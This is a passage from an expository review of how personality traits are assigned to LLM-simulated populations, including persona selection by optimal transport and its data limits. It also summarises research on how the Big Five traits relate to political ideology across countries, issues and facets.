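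A language model can also invent the scores, usually without being asked for them directly. In Bai, Sun and Yin (2024), *Agentic Society*, a program draws a basic profile from census data, such as a 39-year-old divorced woman with a doctorate and a government job. A language model writes a fuller description of her and then answers a Big Five questionnaire in her place, and those answers determine her trait scores. The invented details may also shift her politics, which a personality test would not reveal.

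Giving each agent the scores of a real person requires the most data. Huang and colleagues, for example, gave each of their 438 agents one participant's complete answers. This method preserves every combination of traits in the sample, including ones a modeller might not have thought of. If the data include age, sex and education, it also preserves how these relate to the traits. But the agents can only be as representative of the population as the participants were.

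### What independent draws lose

People who are more agreeable than average also tend to be more conscientious. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, the two traits correlated at .37. If scores follow bell curves, about 310 people in every 1,000 are above average on both traits, compared with 250 in a simulation that draws each score independently.

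Drawing traits independently can produce far too many anxious extraverts. Extraversion and neuroticism correlated at −.49 in the same data, which implies that about 170 people in 1,000 are above average on both, while independent draws give 250. In a crowd simulation where people who are both extraverted and disagreeable push, independent draws would also produce too many likely pushers, because extraversion and agreeableness are positively correlated in these data (.31).

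Drawing traits separately from age, sex and education also removes the links between them. Suppose that conscientiousness in a town averages 3.4 among the young and 3.8 among the old. A program that draws age and conscientiousness separately gives both groups the same average, so it cannot reproduce any difference in their behaviour that comes from conscientiousness. Such links are common enough that some studies correct for them. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* found highly significant correlations between traits and demographic variables in 884 people, and removed them statistically before analysing the brain data.

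A formula like the earlier one for walking speed, again in standard deviations, restores the correlation between two traits:

conscientiousness = 0.37 × agreeableness + 0.93 × a new random draw

The 0.93 is √(1 − 0.37²), which keeps the standard deviation of conscientiousness at 1. The same method works for all five traits, given the ten correlations between them, and the modeller can vary the averages by age, sex or education.

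Choosing which correlations to use is harder. The table adds figures from *Standardization of the NEO-PI-3 in the Greek general population*, *Who excels in online learning in Japan?* and two samples in *The Amsterdam Open MRI Collection*, a brain-scanning project. The last column shows the average of the ten correlations, ignoring their signs.

| Sample and questionnaire | Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Neuroticism and extraversion | Extraversion and agreeableness | Average size |
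|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language BFI, 44 items | .37 | −.49 | .31 | .33 |
| Greece, NEO-PI-3 | .64 | −.55 | .55 | .38 |
| Japan, BFI-2 | .29 | −.20 | .13 | .17 |
| Amsterdam, NEO-FFI, about 930 people | .16 | −.30 | −.13 | .18 |
| Amsterdam, NEO-FFI, 216 people | .20 | −.29 | .20 | .16 |

The choice of questionnaire explains some of the variation. On a ten-item version of the Chinese-language inventory, the average correlation was only .10, as expected from such short scales. But the correlation between extraversion and agreeableness changed sign between the two Amsterdam samples, even though both answered the same questionnaire. A modeller who uses one published set of correlations therefore also reproduces the peculiarities of its sample.

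### Selecting personas to match people

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) try to combine the detail of written personas with the proportions of a human sample. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, they write many more personas than they need and then select among them.

Hu and colleagues build their personas from about 136 million Reddit posts, tweets and blog posts. Filters remove adverts, retweets and short texts. Tweets must have at least 300 characters, more than the standard limit of 280, and only 1.7 million of 88 million remain. The language model Llama 3.3 70B then cleans the texts and keeps those it classifies as personal and harmless. For each author with at least six remaining posts, the model writes a description of up to 100 words. A further check removes the weaker descriptions, leaving 160,409 personas. One is a young woman in Penticton,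 Canada, who likes to start the day with yoga or a walk but struggles with energy because of her early work schedule. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that removing harmful posts can leave too little hardship and social conflict in the pool.

Next, a language model plays each persona and answers the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. Each persona now has a list of 50 answers, x, and each person in the human data has a list of 50 answers, y.

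The first selection step looks for kinds of people that are too common or too rare among the personas:

ratio for persona i = density of humans at xᵢ / density of personas at xᵢ

Density here means how crowded a region of possible answers is. To estimate it, the program places a small bell curve around every human's answers and averages their heights at the persona's position:

density of humans at x = (1/M) × Σⱼ bell curve(x − yⱼ)

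M is the number of humans. The calculation for personas is the same. If 2% of humans and 6% of personas give a cheerful, cooperative pattern of answers, the ratio of the human share to the persona share is 1/3. If 3% of humans and 1% of personas give an anxious, withdrawn pattern, the ratio is 3. The program ranks all personas by this ratio and keeps the top 70%. It uses the ratio only for ranking, so a persona with a ratio of 3 counts no more at this stage than any other persona it keeps.

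The second step uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. One can picture the personas as piles of earth and the humans as holes to fill. The cost of moving earth from persona i to human j depends on how much their answers differ:

Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ ωₖ (xᵢₖ − yⱼₖ)²

Here k runs over the questions and ωₖ is the importance of each. With every ω at 1, a persona and a person who differ by one point on ten questions and agree on the other 40 have a cost of 10. The program looks for the plan Γ that minimises

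Σ Γᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε Σ Γᵢⱼ (log Γᵢⱼ − 1)

where Γᵢⱼ is the amount of earth that goes from i to j. All piles are the same size, and so are all holes. The first sum is the total cost. The second, whose strength is ε, encourages the plan to spread each pile over several holes. Each persona then gets a weight based on its average cost c̄ᵢ under the best plan:

weight = e^(−c̄ᵢ / τ)

The program draws the final 5,000 personas with probabilities proportional to these weights. The constant τ sets how strongly a persona's average cost affects its chance of being drawn. If τ is 1, a persona with an average cost of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with an average cost of 2.

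This favours personas that closely resemble the people the plan pairs them with. It does not guarantee that the final set matches human proportions, so the method has to be judged by its measured results. Neither step can add a type of person who is missing from the personas. If the language model never answers like a hostile and disorganised person, there is no such persona to select.

### How much closer the personas came

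The main distance measure is the average amount trait scores would have to move to turn the simulated distribution into the human one, so zero is a perfect match. The table's first column shows this distance on the Big Five questionnaire, with the language model Qwen2.5-72B playing the personas. The second shows the average of four distance measures on three questionnaires not used in the selection. The third shows the average error in the correlations between the Big Five traits.

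| Personas | Big Five distance | Distance on other questionnaires | Error in trait correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model answers as itself, with high randomness) | .369 | – | – |
| AlignX (public collection) | .342 | .480 | .576 |
| Bavard (public collection) | .307 | .337 | .453 |
| Nemotron (public collection from Nvidia) | .265 | .441 | .800 |
| Written by GPT-4o | .247 | .441 | 1.041 |
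| Random 5,000 from the mined pool | .222 | .239 | .437 |
| Selected 5,000 from the mined pool | .162 | .226 | .424 |

Existing persona sets differed greatly from the human data. In scatter plots of extraversion and emotional stability, their answers bunched together and left out many of the introverted and anxious people in the human data. A better language model helps only a little. When GPT-5.5 played the Nemotron personas, the distance from the human data fell from .265 to .248.

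Hu and colleagues report that their selected personas reduced the error by 38% to 50% compared with the best existing set, depending on the language model and averaged over four measures. Part of that improvement comes from the social media posts, so the fairest test of the selection method is against a random 5,000 personas from the same pool. In that comparison, the Big Five distance fell by 27%.

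The other questionnaires measure grit, concern for future consequences, and traits supposedly typical of firstborn children. On these, the selected personas were 33% closer to the human answers than the best public collection, but selection itself contributed only about 5%. Across five repeated runs, eight of the nine comparisons between random and selected personas showed a significant difference. Selection also improved three of the public collections, so its benefit does not depend on this particular pool.

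The trait correlations hardly improved. An average error of .424 is very large for correlations that average between .16 and .38 in the human samples above. Drawing each trait independently gives correlations of about zero, so the average error would equal the average size of the human correlations. If the human data used here are at all like those samples, independent draws would have a smaller error than every persona set in the table. The simulated correlations must often be far too strong or have the wrong sign. The GPT-4o personas' average error of more than 1 is possible only if some of their correlations have the wrong sign.

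Paglieri and colleagues question whether simulated populations should aim to match human proportions. Someone testing a product wants to find the rare customer who breaks it, so Paglieri and colleagues' generator tries to cover the full range of possible people. They compared the Big Five answers of 100 generated personas with those of 1,000 real people. The personas covered 62.9% of the human range, against 51.5% for Nemotron and 28.1% for agents given only a name. A separate group of real people covered 91.1%. Even with positions spread evenly along each trait, the language model did not produce the full range of human answers. Unlike a product test, an election forecast needs the right proportions. Paglieri and colleagues point out that one can always resample a broad population to match a target, though that requires a good target.

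### Who the million people are

Hu and colleagues use 1,015,341 sets of answers from 223 countries and regions as their target, and describe them as "a representative reference for real-world personality distributions". The answers came from people who took an interactive personality test online, in English, between 2016 and 2018, according to OpenPsychometrics' *IPIP-FFM Dataset* (2018). These people were not selected to represent a wider population. The codebook of an older online data set, hosted by the UW SMART Center (2026), describes a similar test, in which visitors learned at the start that researchers would use their answers and confirmed their consent at the end.

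The target population is therefore English-reading internet users who chose to take a personality test. They may well be more curious or introspective than their neighbours, and including more countries or more people does not correct for that. If trait scores have an SD of 0.8, a million responses reduce the sampling error in the average to about 0.002 points. But if curious people are more likely to take the test and this raises average openness by 0.3, that error remains 0.3 at any sample size.

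Researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. They can't do that here because the data set's description lists answers, response times, screen sizes and locations, but not age, sex or education. Without ages, nobody can use these data to check whether the selected personas have the right links between traits and age, which are among the links that independent draws lose.

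The International Personality Item Pool, whose questionnaire the website used, has no official connection with the data and tells researchers to use them at their own risk. But it considers them well documented, and much better than the site's earlier set of 19,719 cases, in which it is unclear whether a high score means neurotic or emotionally stable.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection and the English-only answers in an appendix. The self-selection also affects some of the independent checks, because the answers to the firstborn questionnaire and the 1,000 people in Paglieri and colleagues' comparison also come from OpenPsychometrics. Good results on these checks partly mean that the personas resemble people who enjoy online questionnaires. But the selection method would work with any human data. To simulate Polish adults, a modeller could use a proper survey of them, if one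 existed with enough personality items.

### A check against age

Another test is whether simulated personality changes with age as it does in people. Bai, Sun and Yin tried this in 2024 and found only weak signs of realism. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), Bai, Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 600 personas for each of four methods. The language model DeepSeek played every persona and answered a 120-item Big Five questionnaire. The researchers then plotted average scores by age and measured how far these curves were from human ones.

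| Source of personas | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census facts, with details from the model | 32.23 | 21.05 | 28.74 | 34.48 | 37.92 | 70.25 |
| The same, with an instruction not to idealise | 26.50 | 24.39 | 30.80 | 29.16 | 30.50 | 63.45 |
| Characters the model wrote as a novelist | 9.98 | 30.80 | 11.92 | 27.55 | 25.95 | 51.21 |
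| Fictional characters by human authors, from Wikidata | 4.85 | 13.77 | 11.07 | 13.23 | 7.28 | 23.75 |

The standard personas were too agreeable, too conscientious and not neurotic enough. Their extraversion and openness also fell much too steeply with age, resembling the stereotype that older people stay at home and dislike new things.

Bai and colleagues conclude that realism rises with the detail of the persona, and call this a scaling law. That name overstates the evidence, which comes from four methods and one language model. Over the first three methods, the distance for extraversion grew from 21.05 to 30.80, even though the total distance fell. The last step also replaced invented people with published characters, so the improvement could come from human authorship, or from the model having read about the characters in training, rather than from detail. Fictional characters are also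 not a sample of any country's population.

The source of the human curves is also unclear. The introduction cites an archive by John Johnson, which contains 619,150 sets of answers according to *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"* (Kajonius and Johnson, 2019). The description of the experiment instead cites a study of Asian international and Euro-American groups. In either case, the test compares averages, so a simulation could match the curves perfectly even if all its 40-year-olds had the same personality.

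### The right traits with the wrong opinions

Giving simulated agents the right distribution of traits, including every correlation between traits, does not show that those traits lead to the right political opinions. Even if the agents also held the right mix of opinions, shuffling the opinions at random among them would leave both distributions unchanged but remove any link between personality and politics.

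Hu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to care about the distribution anyway:

|average outcome for humans − average outcome for personas| ≤ L × distance between their answers

L is the most that the outcome can change when the answers change by one unit. By the inequality, if humans and personas give similar answers, their average outcomes must also be similar. This assumes that the same rule turns answers into outcomes for both groups. If open-minded personas support a policy far more often than equally open-minded people do, the averages can differ widely even when the trait distributions are identical.

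Their results on the World Values Survey, which asks about politics, religion and social norms, suggest that this matters. Using trait-matched personas from the pool, rather than the unmatched pool, reduced the distance from real answers from .815 to .809 in North America and from .846 to .835 in Western Europe, but increased it from .800 to .807 in East Asia. Training a separate search model to find suitable personas for each region reduced the three distances to between .774 and .790, but most of the error remained.

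## What surveys find about traits and political ideology

People who score high on openness tend to be slightly less conservative than people who score low. In the largest meta-analysis, which pooled results from 232 samples totalling 575,691 people, the average correlation between openness and conservatism was −.145. Conscientious people tend to be slightly more conservative, with a correlation of .076, and the correlations for the other three traits are weaker. The correlations are larger in WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) than elsewhere. There is little evidence that openness causes people's political views.

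Earlier estimates for openness were stronger. Jost and colleagues (2003), in *Political conservatism as motivated social cognition*, reported a correlation of −.32 from a meta-analysis of 88 samples in 12 countries. In 2012 Chris Sibley, Danny Osborne and John Duckitt pooled data on 71,895 people and found −.18. Early studies of a subject often overstate its effects, and the choice of countries and questionnaires also changes the average, so the smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean that openness is losing its connection with politics.

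*Personality's Influence on Political Orientation Extends to Concrete Stances of Political Controversy* (Grünhage and Reuter, 2020) lists the 2012 results for all five traits alongside those of later national surveys. *Economic preferences, personality, and voting* (Buser, 2025) gives comparable figures from a Dutch panel that Statistics Netherlands drew at random from the population register. In the table, positive numbers mean that people with more of the trait are more conservative or right-wing.

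| Data | People | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest meta-analysis | 575,691 | −.145 | .076 | weaker | weaker | weaker |
| 2012 meta-analysis | 71,895 | −.18 | .10 | −.01 | −.02 | −.03 |
| Germany, 2019 | 29,015 | −.07 | .06 | .01 | −.04 | −.04 |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | 3,854 | −.17 | .09 | .03 | −.07 | −.04 |
| Netherlands (Buser) | 2,877 | −.11 | .08 | .06 | −.11 | −.06 |

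Openness and conscientiousness each have the same sign in every row, but the sizes vary. In the large German survey, the openness correlation is half the pooled figure. Agreeableness matters as much as openness in the Dutch data but hardly at all in the 2012 meta-analysis.

*Personality and Political Attitudes* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2010), which used an unusually large national survey of registered voters in the United States, found that the traits often affected ideology as much as education or income did. Open people were more liberal on both social and economic questions, and people who were conscientious or emotionally stable were more conservative on both. The results for extraversion and agreeableness depended on the issue.

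In 2008, Dana Carney and colleagues went beyond questionnaires and compared how liberals and conservatives interact with others and what belongings they leave behind. Grünhage and Reuter cite this work among the evidence that conscientiousness predicts attachment to tradition better than it predicts support for economic inequality. According to Buser, Jeffery Mondak found in 2010 that openness strongly predicts political interest, and that open people and extraverted people are both more politically active.

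### What a correlation of −.145 predicts

Openness and conservatism have a correlation of −.145, so they share about 2% of their variance (.145² = .021). All the percentages below are predictions about people based on this correlation, and they depend on the assumption that both measures follow bell curves and are linearly related.

Someone one SD above average on openness has an expected conservatism 0.145 SD below average. But people with that openness score still differ in conservatism, with an SD of √(1 − .021), or 0.99. One of them therefore has a 44% chance of being more conservative than the median person (the share of a bell curve more than 0.145/0.99 SD above its centre), compared with 50% for a random person.

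One can also try to guess which political half of the population people belong to. The rule is to guess "less conservative than the median" for everyone above average on openness, and "more conservative" for everyone else. The share of correct guesses is

1/2 + arcsin(|r|) / π

where |r| is the correlation without its sign and the angle is in radians. For −.145 this gives 54.6%. In a town of 10,000 adults, 5,000 are above average on openness. About 2,730 of them belong to the less conservative half of the town and 2,270 to the more conservative half.

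| Correlation, ignoring sign | Variance in common | Chance of being on the expected side of the median, at one SD above average on the trait | Correct guesses from above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| .076 (conscientiousness) | 0.6% | 53% | 52.4% |
| .145 (openness, largest meta-analysis) | 2.1% | 56% | 54.6% |
| .18 (openness, 2012) | 3.2% | 57% | 55.8% |
| .32 (openness, 2003) | 10.2% | 63% | 60.4% |

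Combining traits improves guesses only a little. If openness and conscientiousness were uncorrelated, the best combination would raise the share of correct guesses from 54.6% to 55.2%. On the same assumption, using all five traits with their 2012 correlations would raise it to 56.7%.

The correlation is weak partly because the scales are unreliable. If the openness scale had a reliability of .70 and the conservatism scale .80, the correlation between perfectly measured openness and conservatism would be .145/√(.70 × .80), or about .19. Openness would still explain less than 4% of the variance in conservatism.

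A single correlation between a trait and left-right position is also a simplification, because it averages over differences within the left and within the right. In the Dutch data, centre-right voters are less open and agreeable than centre-left voters, and more conscientious and emotionally stable, as the usual correlations suggest. But Buser finds that far-left voters are less open and agreeable than the centre-left, and that far-right voters are less conscientious and emotionally stable than the centre-right.

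A modeller can match the pooled estimate with the same kind of formula as for walking speed:

conservatism = −0.145 × openness + 0.99 × individual difference

Nearly all the variation in politics then comes from the second term. In *NPCs Vote!*, Georgeson set the voters' politics through their openness facets, and the correlation is close to −1.

### Other ways of measuring ideology

Most surveys ask people to place themselves on a line from left to right, or from liberal to conservative, but these labels may mean different things to different people. Uhrovič, Halama and colleagues (2023), in *The Big Five Offers Only a Weak Prediction of Politics*, asked 704 Slovaks to place themselves on both lines and to answer more specific questions. Self-placement as conservative correlated at .68 with a scale of social conservatism, but self-placement on the left-right line correlated at only .23 with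 a scale about equality. Using the left-right line to measure Slovaks' views on equality would therefore greatly weaken a study's results.

Scales of specific attitudes have a different weakness. Psychologists who design a conservatism scale choose issues they consider typically conservative, such as capital punishment. Grünhage and Reuter worry that this makes the reasoning circular, because a study using the scale shows how personality relates to the psychologists' idea of conservatism.

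Their alternative was the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular German website that compares a user's positions on current policy questions with those of the parties. Its makers choose questions to distinguish the parties at a particular election, not to measure conservatism. The main sample of 1,219 Germans also completed the NEO-FFI personality questionnaire. People who agreed more with right-of-centre parties were less open, less agreeable and more conscientious, much like people who called themselves right-wing. The link between personality and ideology therefore doesn't depend only on how people label themselves. However, Grünhage and Reuter recruited mainly at universities, so their sample varied less in age, education and politics than the German population.

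A more basic worry is that the same person usually answers both the personality questions and the political ones. Someone who likes to appear tolerant may exaggerate both openness and liberalism, creating a correlation that has nothing to do with the trait itself. Joly, Hofmans and Loewen (2018), in *Personality and Party Ideology Among Politicians*, gave a personality questionnaire to 303 politicians in Canada and the two main regions of Belgium. They avoided this problem by measuring ideology with country experts' ratings of each politician's party, from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right).

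Openness correlated at −.14 with right-wing ideology, almost exactly the pooled figure for the general public. This is good evidence that bias in how people describe themselves doesn't explain the whole correlation, although a party's average position is a crude measure of any one member's views.

The results for the other traits are less informative. Joly and colleagues used the ten-item TIPI, and its two agreeableness items had a reliability of zero in both Belgian groups. The lack of a correlation between agreeableness and ideology in these groups is therefore no evidence that the two are unrelated.

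The figures for conscientiousness also show how pooling different groups can mislead. The correlation between conscientiousness and right-wing politics was .07 in Flanders, −.07 in Wallonia and zero in Canada, but −.09 in the combined sample. Walloon and Canadian politicians rated themselves as more conscientious than Flemish politicians did, and their parties were further left, so combining the groups created an apparent link between conscientiousness and left-wing politics. The link disappeared once the statistical model included the politicians' region or country.

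### Facets that cancel out

A broad trait can correlate weakly with ideology even when its parts correlate more strongly. Agreeableness includes compassion (concern for other people's feelings and needs) and politeness (respect for others and restraint in dealing with them). Jacob Hirsh and colleagues reported in 2010 that compassionate people tend to be more liberal and polite people more conservative.

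Four later American studies, with between 1,123 and 116,406 participants, looked for such differences in all five traits. They used both the BFI-2 and the Big Five Aspect Scales, a questionnaire that divides each trait into two halves. These narrower traits had distinct links with ideology on both questionnaires:

| Broad trait | Linked to liberalism | Linked to conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Aesthetic sensitivity, intellectual curiosity | None |
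| Conscientiousness | None | Orderliness |
| Extraversion | None | Assertiveness |
| Agreeableness | Compassion | Politeness |
| Neuroticism | Withdrawal or depression | None |

This helps explain why agreeableness looks almost irrelevant in the 2012 meta-analysis. Suppose that compassion correlates at .10 with liberalism and politeness at −.10, and that the two correlate at .50 with each other. An agreeableness score that counts them equally then has no correlation with liberalism at all. But among people who are equally polite, someone one SD higher in compassion is on average 0.20 SD more liberal:

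(0.10 + 0.50 × 0.10) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.20

A modeller who describes an agent as "very agreeable" is combining kindness and courtesy, which are associated with opposite political leanings. An agent that is kind but rude could have the same agreeableness score as one that is courteous but cold, yet have quite different politics.

The results for the openness facets also partly answer the objection that questionnaires like the NEO build political content into openness. Enjoying art and being curious about ideas are not political opinions, yet both correlate with liberalism in these studies.

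The part of conscientiousness linked to political ideology appears to be a liking for order more than hard work or reliability. This may be why Joly and colleagues found no link between conscientiousness and ideology among politicians. They consider order and dutifulness the aspects closest to right-wing ideology, but only one of the four adjectives in the TIPI's conscientiousness items, "disorganized", concerns either.

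Trust, one of the BFI-2's agreeableness facets, may predict political attitudes better than agreeableness as a whole. Buser measured trust separately, with questions such as whether most people can be trusted, and found that it correlated at −.37 with sympathy for the two main Dutch far-right parties and their leaders. The correlations were −.20 for agreeableness and −.13 for openness.

Even detailed profiles of liberals and conservatives don't always fit the supporters of particular politicians. *Aspect-Level Personality Characteristics of U.S. Presidential Candidate Supporters* reports two studies with 1,257 participants. Preference for Hillary Clinton was associated with high scores on the artistic and imaginative side of openness, low scores on its intellectual side, and low politeness and volatility. Preference for Bernie Sanders, her rival for the Democratic nomination, was associated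 only with high openness and low volatility. So a simulation of a primary election can't simply give every Democratic voter the profile of a typical liberal.

Besides using facets, researchers can replace the five broad scores with even broader combinations of traits, as *The Circumplex of Personality Metatraits and political behavior* (2026) does. In three representative samples totaling 2,936 Poles, the model predicted turnout and party choice better than the Big Five did, across six elections between 2011 and 2025. The Big Five is convenient for describing people in general, but it wasn't designed to predict votes.

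### The authoritarianism and dominance route

The dual-process model, which John Duckitt proposed in 2001 and later developed with Sibley, connects personality traits to opinions on issues such as immigration and taxes through two sets of attitudes.

People high in right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) value tradition, submit to established authorities, and are hostile towards those who seem to threaten the established order. Social dominance orientation (SDO) is a preference for some groups in society to rank above others. Someone can be high in one and low in the other. For example, a devout villager might want everyone to follow traditional rules but dislike inequality, while a ruthless businessman might care little for tradition but believe that the strong should rule.

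In the model, as Grünhage and Reuter describe it, each attitude grows out of a view of the world:

| Personality | View of the world | Attitude | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low openness and high conscientiousness | A dangerous place | RWA | Resistance to social change |
| Low agreeableness | A competitive jungle | SDO | Acceptance of inequality |

Social circumstances also shape these views of the world, so two people with the same traits may hold different political attitudes if one grew up in a safe town and the other in a violent one.

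Sibley and Duckitt's 2008 meta-analysis supports the RWA part of the model. Low openness was the best predictor of RWA among the five traits, and Sibley and Duckitt described the links with extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability as "negligible". An analysis of 5,914 respondents in the 2012 American National Election Study found the same pattern for openness and conscientiousness. But according to PsyPost's *Personality traits predict authoritarian tendencies, study finds*, more extraverted, agreeable and neurotic people were also more authoritarian. The model does not obviously explain these three results.

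In their German data, Grünhage and Reuter found that RWA and SDO mediated the links between personality and politics, both for self-placement and for the Wahl-O-Mat. Mediation means that a third measure statistically accounts for some or all of the link between two others. If it accounts for all of the link, the correlation between those two equals the product of their correlations with the third. For example, if openness correlated at −.35 with RWA, and RWA at .40 with conservatism, openness would correlate with conservatism at only −.35 × .40 = −.14. The small pooled correlation for openness is thus about what one would expect if personality affected politics only indirectly.

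However, the arithmetic would be the same if conservatism influenced right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), and RWA influenced how people describe their openness. A survey that measures everything once cannot show which direction is correct.

Researchers also disagree about how much RWA and SDO reflect psychology and how much they already reflect politics. Both correlate more strongly with measures of attitudes and values than with the Big Five. Duckitt and Sibley treat them as lasting motivational goals, between personality and opinion. But wanting obedience to traditional authorities is already close to social conservatism, so we would expect RWA to predict social conservatism well. This overlap makes RWA useful as a predictor of social conservatism but less satisfying as an explanation of it.

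In its own tests, *Testing Theories of Threat, Individual Difference, and Ideology* (2024) finds little evidence that people's ideological responses to threat depend on their personalities, although it cites meta-analyses in which experiences of threat correlate with conservatism at between .07 and .28. According to Forsyth's *Political conservatism*, the 2012 meta-analysis found a weaker link between openness and conservatism where threat was greater. A modeller should therefore be cautious about a rule in which an attack or a crisis makes closed-minded agents conservative but doesn't affect open-minded ones.

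Modellers could skip the Big Five and directly give agents scores for right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO). The agents' political opinions would probably be more accurate, but the simulation would show less about personality, because these scores already contain much of the politics it is supposed to produce.

### Traits compared with other predictors

A correlation of −.145 looks less disappointing beside those of the social characteristics that people usually consider important in politics. Buser measured traits, education, income and religiosity in the same Dutch respondents, along with a range of economic preferences. These are some of the correlations with placing oneself further to the right:

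| Characteristic | Correlation with right-wing position |
|---|---|
| Willingness to punish unfair treatment of oneself | .17 |
| Trust in other people | −.15 |
| Honesty-humility | −.15 |
| Household income | .13 |
| Openness | −.11 |
| Agreeableness | −.11 |
| Education | −.10 |
| Conscientiousness | .08 |
| Religiosity | .06 |

Openness predicts ideology about as well as education does and slightly worse than income, much as Gerber and colleagues found in the United States. The low figure for religiosity may be specific to the Netherlands, where religious voters can choose among several Christian parties at different points on the political spectrum.

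The ranking also depends on the outcome being predicted. Education correlates at −.28 with voting for socially conservative parties, twice as strongly as openness (−.14). For voting along the economic line, household income correlates at .21 and openness at only −.04.

Because these characteristics overlap, Buser also used a Shapley decomposition. This method adds groups of predictors to a statistical model in every possible order and averages how much each group improves the model. Personality and economic preferences together accounted for 76% of the explained variance in left-right position, and socioeconomic characteristics for 24%.

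The 76% includes trust, altruism, competitiveness, risk-taking, self-esteem, honesty-humility and the "dark" traits such as narcissism, so it can't be credited to the Big Five alone. It is also a share of a small total, since all these predictors together explained only roughly 15% of the variance. The four best predictors of a right-wing position were low trust, low honesty-humility, high competitiveness and low openness, and only openness is one of the Big Five. A modeller with room for a few more numbers per agent would probably gain more from adding trust and honesty-humility than from measuring extraversion more precisely.

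Uhrovič and colleagues conclude from earlier research that values, right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation, which are closer to politics than the Big Five traits, are also more strongly linked to political orientation. They cite an estimate that personality traits explain roughly 10% of the variance in political beliefs, but warn that the figure depends heavily on the measures and the sample. Explaining 10% would require a combined correlation of about .32, well above what the pooled correlations imply for five broad scores. Measuring facets and using more reliable questionnaires could account for some of the difference.

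Party identity is an even closer measure of political attitudes. You can infer a lot about someone's views on taxes from her identifying as a committed Social Democrat, but mostly because supporting the party already involves having such views. In Buser's study, party choice is therefore one of the outcomes to be explained by traits and circumstances. Openness and party identity are hard to compare fairly because they serve different purposes. Forecasters should use party identity where it is available, but it can't explain why people join one party rather than another.

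Traits can also add to what social characteristics explain. In a British study that Uhrovič and colleagues cite, parents' class, gender, education and occupation explained nearly 10% of the variance in political interest, and adding the Big Five raised this to 14.5%. But the study concerned interest in politics, not which side people were on.

### Large populations and individual voters

Small correlations can still matter when they apply to millions of people. If two regions had a million voters each and were alike except that average openness was 0.2 SD higher in one, and the pooled correlation applied to the difference between regions, the more open region would be 0.029 SD less conservative on average. If 50% of voters in the less open region were more conservative than a fixed point, the share in the more open region would be about 48.8%. In a two-party election split at that point,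 this difference would move about 12,000 votes from one party to the other and change the margin by about 23,000, enough to decide a close race.

This calculation makes the strong assumption that a correlation among individuals also holds between regions. It may not, because regions differ in history, economy and the parties on offer. If the link isn't causal, raising a population's openness might not change its politics. There is also no effect if the two regions have the same average openness, however many voters they have.

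The same correlation is of very little use for predicting an individual voter's politics. Forsyth describes a plan to win votes for Donald Trump by finding "Traditionals", people with high conscientiousness and low openness, and warning them that Hillary Clinton would take away their guns. If the two traits are uncorrelated, the pooled figures give a Traditional who is one SD above average on conscientiousness and one SD below on openness a 59% chance of being more conservative than the median.

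Even with a much richer set of measures, most of the uncertainty about how people vote remains. Buser divided the Dutch parties into five blocs and used a statistical model to estimate each person's probability of voting for each bloc. Buser then calculated how much higher that probability was for the bloc's actual voters than for everyone else. When the model used only age, gender, migration background and household composition, the gap was about 5 percentage points. Adding all the personality traits and economic preferences increased it to about 10 points for four of the blocs and roughly 20 for the populist right. A 10-point gap could mean, for example, that the model gives centre voters a 30% chance of voting for the centre and everyone else a 20% chance.

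## How the link varies by issue, country and political engagement

In Western countries, open people tend to be less conservative on social questions such as abortion. On taxes and welfare, whether open people are more or less conservative can depend on how closely they follow politics. In several formerly communist countries, people who dislike change have tended to place themselves on the left. The pooled correlation of −.145 between openness and conservatism averages over all these cases.

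### Social and economic attitudes

Gerber and colleagues analysed social and economic attitudes separately in their survey of American voters. The economist Bryan Caplan describes their measures in a blog post, *Personality Profile of a Free-Marketeer*. The social questions were about abortion, gay marriage and federal funding of stem cell research. The economic questions were about health care, the minimum wage, privatising Social Security (the state pension), and the choice between taxes and public spending.

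| People high in | Social attitudes | Economic attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | More liberal | More liberal |
| Conscientiousness | More conservative | More conservative |
| Extraversion | No clear link | More conservative |
| Agreeableness | No clear link | More liberal |
| Neuroticism | No clear link | More liberal |

"No clear link" refers to the t-value, an estimate divided by its standard error, which researchers usually want to be at least about 2. For extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the t-values ranged from 0.02 to 1.67 on social attitudes and from 7.13 to 15.19 on economic ones. Values that high rule out chance, but even weak links produce them in a very large survey. Caplan also wonders whether these few issues happen to be ones on which personality matters a lot.

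According to Wikisum, an archive of unsigned notes by graduate students, Gerber and colleagues expected agreeable people to support economic help for the disadvantaged out of altruism, but to be conservative on social issues for the sake of harmony. Only the economic prediction has clear support. The notes also describe emotionally stable people as more conservative on both economic and social issues, but the estimate for social issues is too uncertain to support that.

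Results from other countries partly agree. *Personality traits, income, and economic ideology* (Bakker, 2017) used data from Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States. Conscientious people were more economically conservative, and agreeable and neurotic people were less so. In all three countries, agreeableness was more weakly linked to economic views among poor people than among wealthier ones. This may be because poor people stand to gain from redistribution however agreeable they are, while wealthier people need some generosity to support it.

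Combining social and economic attitudes into one score assumes that they go together. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, checked this with surveys from 99 nations. They found that a negative correlation between the two kinds of conservatism was more common than a positive one. In such countries, a single score can hide most of what personality predicts. Suppose openness correlates at −.20 with social conservatism and at .10 with economic conservatism, and the two kinds of conservatism correlate at −.10. The correlation between openness and their average is then only

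(−0.20 + 0.10) / √(2 + 2 × (−0.10)) = −0.07

### The environment, participation and foreign policy

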